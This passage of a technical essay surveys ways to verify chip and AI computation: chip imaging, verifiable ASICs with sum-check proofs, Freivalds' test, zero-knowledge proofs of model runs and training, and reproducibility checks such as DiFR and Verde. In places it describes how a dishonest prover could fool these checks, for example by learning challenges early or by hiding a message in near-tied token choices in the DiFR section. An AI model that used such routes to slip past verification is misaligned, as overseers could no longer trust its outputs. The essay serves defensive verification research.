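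The difficulty of inspecting a chip depends as much on its size as on its process node. Suppose an electron microscope records ten million pixels per second. Imaging a 4 mm² chip made on a 28 nm process, with pixels 20 nm wide, would take about 17 minutes per layer. An 800 mm² accelerator die made on a leading-edge process might need 5 nm pixels, which would take 37 days per layer, or about two years for 20 layers. Multi-beam microscopes could shorten this. Removing the layers might be even harder than imaging them. The lowest wires are only a few tens of nanometres thick, while the die is about 28 mm wide, so technicians would have to keep the surface flat to about one part in a million.

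A modern accelerator package also contains more than one die, and its memory dies are stacked. Infrared light reflects off the metal of the first die it reaches, so IRIS cannot image the dies beneath it. Technicians would have to separate each memory stack and inspect its dies individually. Stacking logic dies on top of each other, as Huawei plans to do, would create the same problem for the processor.

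Comparing a chip with its layout also depends on having the right layout file. If an attacker altered the file before the verifier received it, the chip and the file will still match. The verifier therefore needs a file it can trace back to a design it has checked. A commitment to the file made before manufacture would show whether anyone had changed it since. Without a trustworthy file, the verifier can compare chips only with one another, which will not reveal a change they all share.

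For open security chips, a verifier can obtain most of the layout file, but not the memory and analogue blocks. The layouts of commercial accelerators are secret, so an outside verifier could not compare a chip with its layout even if it had the time and equipment to image the whole chip.

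## Proofs that an older trusted chip can check

An outside verifier cannot practically inspect a whole accelerator, but it could require the accelerator to prove that its results are correct. The verifier would then have to trust only the chip that checks the proofs, which an older foundry can make. Wahby, Howald and colleagues worked out this arrangement in *Verifiable ASICs* in 2016. An ASIC is a chip built for one task.

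The buyer turns the computation it wants into designs for two chips, a prover and a verifier. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the prover, which contains the circuits for the computation and a module that produces proofs, as NYU Tandon's *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage* explains. A trusted foundry makes the verifier on an older process, and a trusted integrator joins the two chips. Suppose the buyer wants a firewall that decides which network packets to let through. Each packet goes to the verifier, which forwards it to the prover. The prover sends back a decision and a proof, and the verifier acts on the decision only if the proof passes.

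The buyer could instead ask the trusted foundry for a slower firewall that needs no proofs. The pair of chips makes sense only if it costs less than that. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full accounting for verifiable outsourcing*, write the condition as

V + P + precomputation < F

V and P are the resources used to run the verifier and the prover, and F is the resources used to run the computation on the trusted chip alone. Precomputation is work that must be done before the verifier can check a proof. Resources can be measured as energy per run, a proxy for operating costs, or as chip area divided by throughput, a proxy for manufacturing costs.

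A valid proof, like a match between two chips' outputs, supports only the claim that a result came from the declared computation.

### Layers of additions and multiplications

In an interactive proof, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. This design is based on the version that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, which works on computations made up only of additions and multiplications. All the numbers are remainders after division by a fixed prime *p*, so if *p* is 101, 60 + 50 gives 9. The operations are arranged in layers, and each operation takes two values from the layer before it. For example, a computation with the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 might compute 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 × 5 = 20 in the first layer, and 5 × 20 = 100 in the second.

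To check a layer without recomputing it, the verifier treats its values as points on a polynomial. The middle layer in the example has the value 5 at position 0 and 20 at position 1, and the line 5 + 15x passes through both. If the prover had computed 21 instead of 20, the line would be 5 + 16x. The two lines agree at x = 0 and differ at the other 100 possible values of x. At x = 3, they give 50 and 53.

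A layer with 2^k values is represented by a polynomial in *k* variables, one for each binary digit of a value's position. If *p* is large, changing a single value in the layer changes the polynomial at almost every point. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (Thaler, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) compares this to an error-correcting code, which turns messages that differ in one place into codewords that differ nearly everywhere. A check at one random point can therefore reveal one wrong value among thousands.

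The verifier also needs a formula that connects neighbouring layers. If W(h) is the value at position *h* in one layer, the value at position *g* in the next layer is the sum, over every pair of positions h₀ and h₁, of

add(g, h₀, h₁) × (W(h₀) + W(h₁)) + mult(g, h₀, h₁) × W(h₀) × W(h₁)

The function *add* is 1 if operation *g* adds the values at h₀ and h₁, and 0 otherwise. The function *mult* does the same for multiplications. So all the terms except one are zero, and the remaining one is the correct sum or product. This is a roundabout way to write a single addition, but it puts the layer into a form that the verifier can check with little computation.

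### A small sum-check

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, verifies the sum of a polynomial's values over every combination of 0s and 1s. Take f(a, b) = a²b + 3a + 2b, with *p* = 101. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 11. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in *a* alone, which it gets by adding f(a, 0) and f(a, 1). The verifier adds the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 and compares the result with the claimed sum.
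2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, here 5, and sends it to the prover. The value of the first polynomial at 5 becomes the new sum that the prover has to justify.
3. The prover sends f(5, b), a polynomial in *b* alone. The verifier again adds its values at 0 and 1 and compares the result with the new sum.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *b*, here 7. It compares the second polynomial's value at 7 with f(5, 7), which it computes itself.

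The table shows an honest run, and a run in which the prover claims that the sum is 12.

| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 11 | 12 |
| First polynomial | a² + 6a + 2 | a² + 7a + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Value at the random point 5 | 57 | 62 |
| Second polynomial | 27b + 15 | 32b + 15 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 15 + 42 = 57 | 15 + 47 = 62 |
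| Value at the random point 7 | 2 | 37 |
| f(5, 7) | 2 | 2 |
| Result | accepted | rejected |

The dishonest prover passes the first comparison, but only by sending a false polynomial. At the random point this polynomial gives 62 instead of 57, so the prover has to send another false polynomial to justify the 62. It cannot justify a false value this way in the last step, because the verifier computes f(5, 7) itself.

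A false claim passes only if a random challenge lands on a point where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and two different lines at no more than one. A dishonest prover's chance of success is therefore at most 2/101 in the first round and 1/101 in the second, or about 3 per cent altogether. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives the general limit as the sum of the polynomials' degrees across all rounds, divided by the number of possible challenges. A large enough prime makes the chance tiny because it increases the number of possible challenges.

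The verifier saves work when the sum is long. With 20 variables, the sum has more than a million terms, but the verifier checks only 20 short polynomials and one value of f. If the verifier can't compute that value itself, it needs another trustworthy way to get it. In *zkBridge* (2022), a system for passing information between blockchains, the prover can commit to f in advance and later prove its value at the chosen point.

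### Working back from the answer

Verifiable ASICs get the final value of each sum-check differently. The proof starts with the outputs and works back to the inputs one layer at a time.

The verifier first picks a random point on the polynomial for the output layer and computes its value from the prover's answer. By the formula above, this value should equal a sum over the layer before, so the two chips run a sum-check on that sum. The last step of the sum-check requires the values of the earlier layer's polynomial at two random points. The verifier can't compute these values without repeating the computation, so it asks the prover for them. The next sum-check tests whether the values the prover sends are correct.

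If each claim became two at every layer, there would be more than a million after 20 layers, so the verifier merges each pair into one. The prover describes the polynomial's values along the straight line through the two points. The verifier checks that the description matches both claims, then picks a random point on the line. The described value at that point becomes the single claim for the next sum-check. When the proof reaches the inputs, the verifier can check the last claim without the prover's help, because it supplied the inputs.

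The chance that a wrong answer gets through follows from the degrees of the polynomials. Let *G* be the number of values in each layer, *d* the number of layers, and |y| the number of outputs. With logarithms to base 2, a position has log *G* binary digits. The sum runs over two positions, so each sum-check has 2 log *G* rounds. Each round uses a polynomial of degree 2, which contributes 4 log *G* per layer, and the line contributes another log *G*. The first random point adds log |y|. Dividing by |F|, the number of possible challenges, gives the bound for Zebra, the system that Wahby, Howald and colleagues designed:

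error ≤ (⌈log |y|⌉ + 5d log G) / |F|

For a computation with *d* = 20, *G* = 2^14, as many outputs as there are values in a layer, and |F| equal to the prime 2^61 − 1, the numerator is 14 + 5 × 20 × 14 = 1,414 and the denominator is about 2.3 × 10^18. The verifier therefore accepts a wrong answer with a probability of at most about 6.1 × 10^−16, or one in 1.6 quadrillion, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. By contrast, random re-execution on 28 nm chips would almost always miss a single forged result.

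The proof's security depends on the prover not knowing the challenges in advance. Some systems avoid the back-and-forth by computing each challenge from a hash of all the earlier messages, which also lets other parties check the proof later. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* warns that this works only if the hash covers everything sent so far. Computing challenges this way also weakens the deterrent, because a cheater could test false proofs in private and submit only one that passes. Designers using this method would want a prime much larger than 2^61 − 1. With a live verifier, the first false proof will almost certainly expose the prover, which is enough to deter a covert adversary.

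### How the verifier's work grows

Running the computation directly takes *d* × *G* operations. The verifier's work, excluding precomputation and constant factors, grows as *d* log *G* + |x| + |y|, where |x| is the number of inputs and |y| is the number of outputs. The table assumes as many inputs and outputs as there are values in a layer.

| Computation | Direct execution | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
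| 20 layers of 16,384 operations | 327,680 | 33,048 |
| Twice as wide | 655,360 | 65,836 |
| Twice as deep | 655,360 | 33,328 |

Most of the verifier's work is reading the inputs and outputs, so doubling the width nearly doubles its work, while doubling the depth adds less than 1 per cent. Proofs save the most work when a computation does a lot of arithmetic on relatively little data.

The proof is small. In the first example, the prover sends about 2,000 numbers, or 16 kB, while the inputs and outputs take up 262 kB. A proof checker therefore needs much less bandwidth than TrustGuard's Sentry, but the prover has to do a lot of extra computation.

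In the original protocol, the prover had to add up about *G*² terms for each layer, or 268 million in the example. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to about *G* terms per round by skipping the pairs of positions that no operation connects. But when Thaler and colleagues ran the prover on a GPU in 2012, it was still 100 to 500 times slower than an ordinary program that computed the same answers without proofs. With an overhead this large, a verifiable ASIC is practical only if the prover's chip is much more efficient than the verifier's.

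### Zebra's simulated chips

Zebra's prover has a separate unit for every layer, and each unit has a dedicated circuit for every operation in its layer. The units work like an assembly line, each proving its layer for a different input at the same time, so the chip can finish proofs at a steady rate even though each proof requires hundreds of exchanges with the verifier. The verifier is also divided into layers.

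Zebra's designers estimated the area and energy of both chips without manufacturing them. They described the chips in a hardware description language and used design software to convert the descriptions into gates, which gave estimates at 350 nm and 45 nm. They then extrapolated to 7 nm for the untrusted prover. Their main comparison is therefore between a 350 nm process from 1997, the era of the Pentium II, and a 7 nm process that was still about two years away in 2016. They limited each chip to 200 mm² and total power to 150 W.

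A model combined these estimates with the number of operations in each computation. The 2017 study used the same estimates for arithmetic, storage, communication and random numbers. Wahby and colleagues fitted their energy model to simulations of the circuits, run one clock cycle at a time, and spot-checked it with further simulations. The model's estimate for running the protocol covers only the arithmetic circuits. The researchers expected the control logic to add a negligible amount but left confirming this to future work. The simulations are good evidence that the circuits work and of how many steps they need, but weaker evidence of how much power a real pair of chips would use.

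Zebra outperformed direct computation on the trusted chip only when the trusted manufacturing process was more than a decade older than the untrusted one and the computation had at least tens of thousands of operations. Under these conditions, it performed two to three times as well on large number-theoretic transforms, a counterpart of the Fourier transform that works with remainders, and about twice as well on elliptic-curve multiplication, a common step in cryptography.

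In the elliptic-curve test, Zebra was useful only within a narrow range. The multiplication consists of 255 repetitions of a short calculation, which Zebra handled in blocks of five. It needed about 100 of these calculations running in parallel to break even, and could fit at most 1,150 on the chip. To save area, its designers also required all the calculations in one run to use the same secret multiplier, which only some applications allow. The limit for any computation was about 500,000 operations in total.

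Comparisons, branches and unpredictable memory accesses are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. For example, a program that chooses between two calculations has to do both and discard one result. According to Wahby and colleagues, translating an unsuitable program adds so much overhead that proofs would save work only on computations far larger than existing systems can handle. A real firewall would be harder to build this way than the example at the start of this section suggests.

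### Precomputation and isolation

Zebra's results leave out the precomputation. At the end of each sum-check, the verifier has to evaluate the functions *add* and *mult* at the random points. These functions describe the wiring of the whole layer, so evaluating them takes work proportional to *G* for each layer and *d* × *G* for the whole computation. This is as much work as executing the computation directly, so it would cancel the savings.

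The work doesn't depend on the inputs, so a trusted party could do it in advance. But each set of results works for only one set of random challenges. If the verifier reused challenges, the prover would know them beforehand and could prepare a false proof. Every run therefore needs new results, and Zebra's designers assumed that someone would deliver them daily on hard drives. In 2017 Wahby and colleagues, including three of Zebra's five designers, called this assumption "preposterous".

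For a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, the precomputed values include at least 340 numbers per run, or 2.7 kB. At 10,000 runs per second, this comes to about 2.4 TB a day, which fits on one drive. However, producing the numbers requires a trusted computer so powerful that a buyer who had one could run the original computation on it. Relying on such a computer makes more sense if one trusted party supplies the same numbers to many pairs of chips. But then the provers must not communicate with each other, since one that had already seen the challenges could pass them on.

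To keep the challenges secret, the integrator must also build the device so that the prover cannot learn the verifier's random numbers early, whether through a shared power supply or electrical emissions. The verifier chip needs its own source of random numbers, and a trojan in that source would undermine every proof. As with TrustGuard's Sentry, all inputs and outputs must pass through the verifier.

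The integrator must also connect the chips closely enough that moving data between them doesn't use up the energy saved. This makes the packaging plant part of the trusted computing base, along with the older foundry and the software that generated the verifier's design. A verifier that doesn't control the site would also need tamper-evident packaging.

### Counting every cost

Giraffe, the system in the 2017 study, does not rely on free precomputation. It applies to computations that consist of *N* identical copies working on different inputs. Because the copies have the same wiring, the verifier evaluates *add* and *mult* once per layer and uses the results for all of them. The verifier chip does this work itself, and the comparison counts this work.

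Two changes to the protocol help offset this overhead. The first reduces the prover's work. In the sum-check, each random choice fixes one variable and halves the number of combinations left to add up. Giraffe first fixes the variables that identify the copies, so the prover processes *N* copies in the first round, then *N*/2, then *N*/4, and so on. The total is less than 2*N*, whereas in the earlier order the prover had to process all *N* copies in each of the first 2 log *G* rounds. For large *N*, the prover does only about ten times as much work as the computation itself requires.

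The second change speeds up the step that takes the verifier the most computation, evaluating the polynomials for the inputs and outputs at a random point. Each evaluation takes *NG* + 4√(*NG*) − 4 multiplications in Giraffe, compared with about 3*NG* in Zebra. For 1,024 copies with 20 layers of 256 operations, half of them multiplications, running all the copies directly takes 2.62 million multiplications. The verifier's two evaluations take 528,000, about a fifth as many.

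In the simulations, once there were enough copies, Giraffe used roughly a third to a fifth of the energy that the trusted chip would use alone. The verifier used nearly all of this energy, and the 7 nm prover used a few per cent at most. A prover that used no energy would hardly improve the result, because the verifier would still have to read every input and output. The savings are larger for deeper computations and for those with more multiplications, which take much more energy on the trusted chip than additions do. In one test, a block of code was worth handing to the prover only if multiplications made up more than about 20 per cent of its operations.

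Giraffe breaks even at about 30 copies. This number barely depends on the size of each copy, because a larger copy increases the precomputation and the savings in proportion. It does fall as layers get wider, from about 40 copies for layers of eight operations to about 20 for layers of more than 1,024. Giraffe can handle about 50 copies of the maximum size, 1.5 million operations each, which is roughly 150 times as many operations as Zebra can handle.

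On elliptic-curve multiplication, Giraffe needs about 600 parallel calculations to break even, six times as many as Zebra. Wahby and colleagues point out that Zebra's figure is lower because it treats precomputation as free. Giraffe also does less well on manufacturing costs. The prover often takes up most of the chip area, and if the layers are wide or there are many copies, the prover and verifier together can cost more to make than a trusted chip of the same speed.

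Giraffe's compiler makes the method somewhat more widely useful. It can cut a program into pieces, send only the suitable ones to the prover, and run the rest on the trusted chip. It can also turn a long loop into parallel copies by cutting it into equal segments. The prover supplies the values at the segment boundaries, and the verifier uses each segment's output as the next one's input, so a false value would make one of the proofs fail.

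Neither Zebra's nor Giraffe's proof system could handle the whole of an image-matching program, because the program uses the result of a coarse search to decide where to look more closely. When the compiler left that decision to the trusted chip, the program broke even at about 30 parallel searches and eventually used a fifth of the energy.

SNARKs, a family of short proofs that need no back-and-forth, avoid some of these restrictions. They work on computations that do not divide neatly into layers, and one precomputation serves any number of later runs. But Wahby and colleagues report that a system called Pinocchio needed more than 6,000 runs to make up for the work of its precomputation, even on matrix multiplication, which suits it well. Another system needed more than 90,000. These figures don't include the prover's work. SNARK provers also looked hard to build as dedicated hardware at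 the time. Five years later, *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 128 papers on verified computation, found that the prover's overhead still limited such systems to smaller computations.

### Trusted 28 nm against untrusted 3 nm

A verifier today would more likely have access to a 28 nm process than a 350 nm one, and the prover would come from a 3 nm plant. Chipmakers introduced the 28 nm process in 2011 and the 3 nm process in 2022, so the pair just meets Zebra's condition that the processes be more than a decade apart. But that condition is a proxy for a gap in efficiency, and efficiency improved more slowly in those years than before.

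Wahby and colleagues put the prover's advantage in their setting at about 10^8. This seems to combine the savings in area and energy under the classical scaling rule, since 350 nm is 50 times 7 nm, and 50² × 50³ is about 3 × 10^8. The same calculation for 28 nm and 3 nm gives only about 70,000, and the true figure must be far lower because the classical rule stopped working before either process existed.

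The simulations do not cover this pair. They varied the trusted process from 130 to 500 nm and the untrusted one from 7 to 45 nm, and found that the advantage shrank as the gap narrowed. A rough estimate is still possible. Let *v* be the verifier's work as a share of direct execution, *c* the prover's work as a multiple of direct execution, and *k* the number of times less energy the untrusted chip uses per operation. Dividing the break-even condition by F gives

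v + c/k < 1

With Giraffe's figures of about 0.2 for *v* and 10 for *c*, *k* must exceed 12.5. The scaling estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that energy per operation fell by a factor of 3 between 16 nm and 3 nm, so the step from 28 nm to 16 nm would have to reduce it by a further factor of more than four. If that step reduced it by a factor of three, *k* would be 9, and the two chips together would use about 30 per cent more energy than a 28 nm chip running the computation alone.

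Comparing complete accelerators gives a slightly more favourable result. Google's 28 nm TPU servers are about 16 times less efficient than Nvidia's Rubin, and a *k* of 16 would save about 17 per cent of the energy. But part of that gap comes from better design, which a new 28 nm chip could also use. A small saving would hardly justify the extra manufacturing costs, the trusted packaging and the restriction to batches of identical computations. For general computations, Verifiable ASICs are probably not economical when a 28 nm chip checks a 3 nm chip.

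The calculation assumes that one buyer pays for both chips. When a verifier checks someone else's data centre, the owner pays for the prover, and the verifier needs only V + precomputation < F. With Giraffe's figures, the same 28 nm chips could check about five times as many results through proofs as through re-execution. But the owner would have to do ten times the original work for each result it proved.

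An AI company could not feasibly prove all its results with that much extra work, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the owner first committed to all its results and then proved one in 1,000, its work would increase by about 1 per cent on average. Re-executing the same sample instead would avoid the owner's overhead and most of the complexity, but would take the verifier about five times as much work.

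All these figures also apply only to computation that naturally uses arithmetic modulo a large prime. AI accelerators mostly multiply 8-bit numbers, and a 61-bit multiplication takes roughly 58 times as many elementary steps, so proving general AI computing this way would take much more computation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work, has enough structure to be checked with less computation.

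## Checking neural-network computation

A verifier can check a matrix product with far less arithmetic than computing it requires, using a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. The method works only for exact multiplication, but neural networks also contain other operations, and accelerators round their results. A verifier can instead ask for a cryptographic proof of the whole run, or repeat a random sample of the work.

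### Freivalds' test

Suppose a prover claims that the matrix C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. Computing the product the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. The verifier instead draws a vector *r* of *n* random numbers and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C = AB, the two are equal. The verifier multiplies B by *r* first and then A by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes *n*² multiplications, and the test needs three such products, for a total of 3*n*² multiplications.

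Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (2, 3), B*r* is (28, 38), and A(B*r*) and C*r* are both (104, 236). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, C*r* would be (104, 239), and the verifier would reject the product.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For *n* = 8,192, a realistic size for a large language model, the full product takes about 550 billion multiplications and the test takes 201 million, about 2,700 times fewer.

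The chance of missing an error is easiest to work out for remainders modulo a prime *p*. If C is wrong, the difference C − AB has at least one row with a non-zero entry, and the test misses the error only if that row multiplied by *r* gives zero. For any choice of the other numbers in *r*, only one of the *p* possible values for the number that multiplies the non-zero entry gives zero. The chance is therefore at most 1/*p*, or less than one in 2 × 10^18 for the prime 2^61 − 1. If the verifier draws only zeros and ones, each vector has up to a 1/2 chance of missing the error, and 20 vectors are needed to reduce that to about one in a million. The prover must commit to C before it learns *r*, because otherwise it could construct a wrong matrix that passes.

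A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix X, which has one row per token, by a matrix of weights W. With 2,048 tokens and an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix, the product takes 137 billion multiplications and the test about 101 million. Computing W*r* takes two-thirds of the test's multiplications. The weights stay the same between runs, so the verifier can compute W*r* once and reuse it as long as *r* remains secret, which reduces the test to 34 million multiplications. The verifier then needs only one number for each row of W instead of the weights. For a trillion-weight model made of such matrices, those numbers take up about 1 GB, compared with 1,000 GB for the weights.

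However, the checker has to receive the inputs and outputs of every layer. These amount to one number for every 4,096 multiplications, so an Nvidia Rubin running at its peak rate would produce at least 2.1 TB of this data per second. An older chip could apply the test to only a sample of the work.

### Slalom and SafetyNets

Tramèr and Boneh used Freivalds' test in Slalom, a system they published in 2019. Its trusted part was an enclave, a protected area inside an Intel processor. The enclave was slow at running neural networks, so it had an untrusted GPU compute the matrix products, checked the results, and computed everything else itself. On standard image-recognition networks, this gave 6 to 20 times the throughput of running the whole network in the enclave.

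Slalom can also hide the inputs from the GPU. The enclave adds random numbers to the inputs before sending them, then subtracts what those numbers contributed to the product. With this protection, throughput was 4 to 11 times that of the enclave alone. But each run needs new random numbers, and someone has to multiply them by the weights in advance, which takes as much work as the multiplications the enclave hands to the GPU. Zebra's precomputation had the same problem.

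SafetyNets, which Ghodsi, Gu and Garg published in 2017, uses a sum-check designed for matrix multiplication. The server running the neural network sends a short proof with its answer, so the client doesn't have to examine every layer's output. The researchers tested the method on networks with three and four layers, which classified 99.4 per cent of handwritten digits correctly and reached 75.22 per cent accuracy on a speech-recognition task. The researchers reported that it took little computing time for both the client and the server.

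Slalom and SafetyNets deal differently with non-linear operations, the steps between matrix products that neither Freivalds' test nor a sum-check for matrices can check. Slalom's enclave performs these steps itself, which is practical because they are a small part of the arithmetic. However, the trusted chip must be able to compute exponentials and square roots as well as compare numbers. SafetyNets uses networks whose only non-linear step is squaring, which is just another multiplication. But large language models rely on other functions, and squaring doubles the number of digits at every layer.

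Rounding is a more serious obstacle. An accelerator that works with floating-point numbers rounds as it adds, so even a correctly computed C differs slightly from AB, and the test fails. The verifier could accept small differences, but then it would also accept tampering within that tolerance. Slalom avoids this by converting the network to whole numbers small enough for the GPU to add exactly. Accelerators that multiply 8-bit integers also give exact results, because the sum of 8,192 such products is at most about 134 million, which fits into a 32-bit register. But newer chips such as Rubin are designed more for floating-point formats. Freivalds' test is therefore best suited to models that a developer has converted to integers.

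### Zero-knowledge proofs of model runs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. An AI company can use one to show that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret.

The company first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each run it wants to prove, it repeats the calculation with whole numbers modulo a prime and keeps all the intermediate values. It then proves the matrix products by sum-check. For non-linear functions, it proves that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. Finally, it "opens" the commitments by proving that the values it used match the committed ones. It masks its messages with random numbers so that they reveal nothing else about the weights.

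In 2024 a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100. At the chip's peak 16-bit rate, the pass itself would take about 0.17 seconds, so the proof took roughly 4,700 times as long. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at this speed. That estimate is far too high because it assumes a separate proof for every token, when a single pass can cover all the tokens once the answer exists.

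More recent systems do this. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected the costs that developers have reported, some of which appear here:

| What the system proves | Model | Reported cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s per token | one A100 |
| A whole generated text (DeepProve) | 124 million | 0.34–0.47 s per token | server CPU |
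| Generated text (Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | one H100 |
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s per step | one A100 |

The systems use different security levels and number formats, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The Attestable result would be a large advance, but it comes from a company blog post that has not been peer reviewed. The post also describes a GPU serving one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many requests together and get far more tokens from each chip. Proving a fine-tuning step still takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

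Proving takes so much computation partly because many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, far longer than accelerators are built for. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the related data occupy about 2.9 TB. The prover can run on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found no single bottleneck. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to a 7-billion-parameter model's weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, while opening those to the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the short input and 54.6 seconds for the long one. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, but recalculating the model took longer at 2,048. A proof can also fail for lack of memory. Proving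 one fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds on an 80 GB A100 but needed more memory than the 40 GB version has.

These results make it harder to build a chip that speeds up proofs in general. Most designs accelerate one or two cryptographic operations, and only three of the 20 that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tested on machine learning. Checking the proofs can also be slow. It took a few seconds with DeepProve but 14 to 31 per cent of the proving time with VeriLoRA, which would be a heavy load for an older trusted chip.

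Sampling reduces the computation needed for proofs. At zkLLM's speed, a single A100 could prove 299 randomly chosen passes in under three days, which gives a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who misreports 1 per cent of its runs. The verifier would never handle the developer's weights or its customers' data.

But each proof covers a whole-number approximation of the model, so its output may differ slightly from the accelerator's. The verifier must still decide whether the approximation alone explains the difference. Cankaya also notes that standard systems reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, though they hide the weights. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture too, but only for an older type of network used mainly for images.

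### Proposals for proving training

A large training run has a great many steps, each spread over thousands of accelerators. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove parts of such a run.

The developer commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights before training. During each training step, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer, while a separate device hashes the messages between machines. An auditor later selects a step. The developer reruns it on its own GPUs and proves that the values match the earlier hashes and follow from one another. The proof reproduces the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, so it avoids the mismatch between the real model and a whole-number version.

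Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs give repeatable results, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The estimate assumes the slowdown would be the same on a much larger cluster, and it leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. If the developer splits single layers across several GPUs, the current settings for repeatable results reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 per cent, so someone would have to write new software.

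Another weakness of the proposal is that, to save work, the proof checks only randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 100 of the 67 million entries in an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix were wrong, 300 checks would have only about one chance in 2,200 of finding any of them. Freivalds' test would catch even one wrong entry, but it needs exact arithmetic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, which use only some of a model's weights for each token. Many leading models use both. For now, the proposal gives more reason to research the idea than to think a verifier could rely on it.

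### Why the same model gives different numbers

A verifier who can see the weights and data can run the computation again, but the answer may differ even when nobody has cheated. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token.

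The main cause is that rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, they make 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

An accelerator divides a matrix product into thousands of partial sums, and the order in which it adds them depends on the chip, the software and the shape of the matrices. The shape changes with the batch size, the number of requests that the accelerator processes together, so a user's answer can change when other people use the service at the same time. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials in different ways.

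Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether any of this variation is truly random. He ran a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on each of seven types of Nvidia GPU, and the ten results on each type were identical to the last bit. The A100 and the H100 gave different results, but different versions of the A100 agreed. In his wider tests with unmodified software, he found randomness only in some programs for models with integer weights. Those programs add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

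The prover can record the causes of most of the variation. A verifier can tolerate the variation, require everyone to add numbers in the same order, or reproduce the prover's exact rounding.

### DiFR

DiFR tolerates small numerical differences but leaves the prover little room to exploit them. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The prover and the verifier generate this noise from the same seed. The verifier runs the model over the finished text, adds the same noise, and measures how far each of the prover's tokens scores below the verifier's top token. If the top token scores 7.31, rounding could explain why the prover chose a token that scores 7.30, but not one that scores 4.00.

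Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. For each model, they collected about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups ran the model as agreed but on different GPUs or software. Others used the wrong seed, altered the amount of random noise, or stored weights or working data in fewer bits than agreed.

After 100 to 500 tokens, the test almost perfectly separated honest runs of the two smaller models from runs with 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting working data stored in 8 bits took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard test missed a 10 per cent increase in the noise when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. The verifier could detect this increase when it used the same hardware and software as the prover.

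This method adds no work for the prover, and the verifier can process a finished text three to five times as fast as the prover generated it. In a second version, the prover also sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, usually a few bytes per token. This version detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model can process the text, so the prover could have written the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards.

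Any tolerance leaves a prover some freedom, which it could use to hide a message in its answers by choosing between tokens with nearly equal scores. DiFR can limit the size of such a message but can't rule it out. The verifier must also decide which differences to accept as honest. For the 30-billion-parameter model, switching from one widely used software package to another changed the results about as much as using 8-bit working data, which the test was supposed to detect.

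### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes every machine add numbers in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, computes the entries of a matrix in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. Any two machines that run the computation correctly then get identical results, so a mismatch must come from a fault or a false claim.

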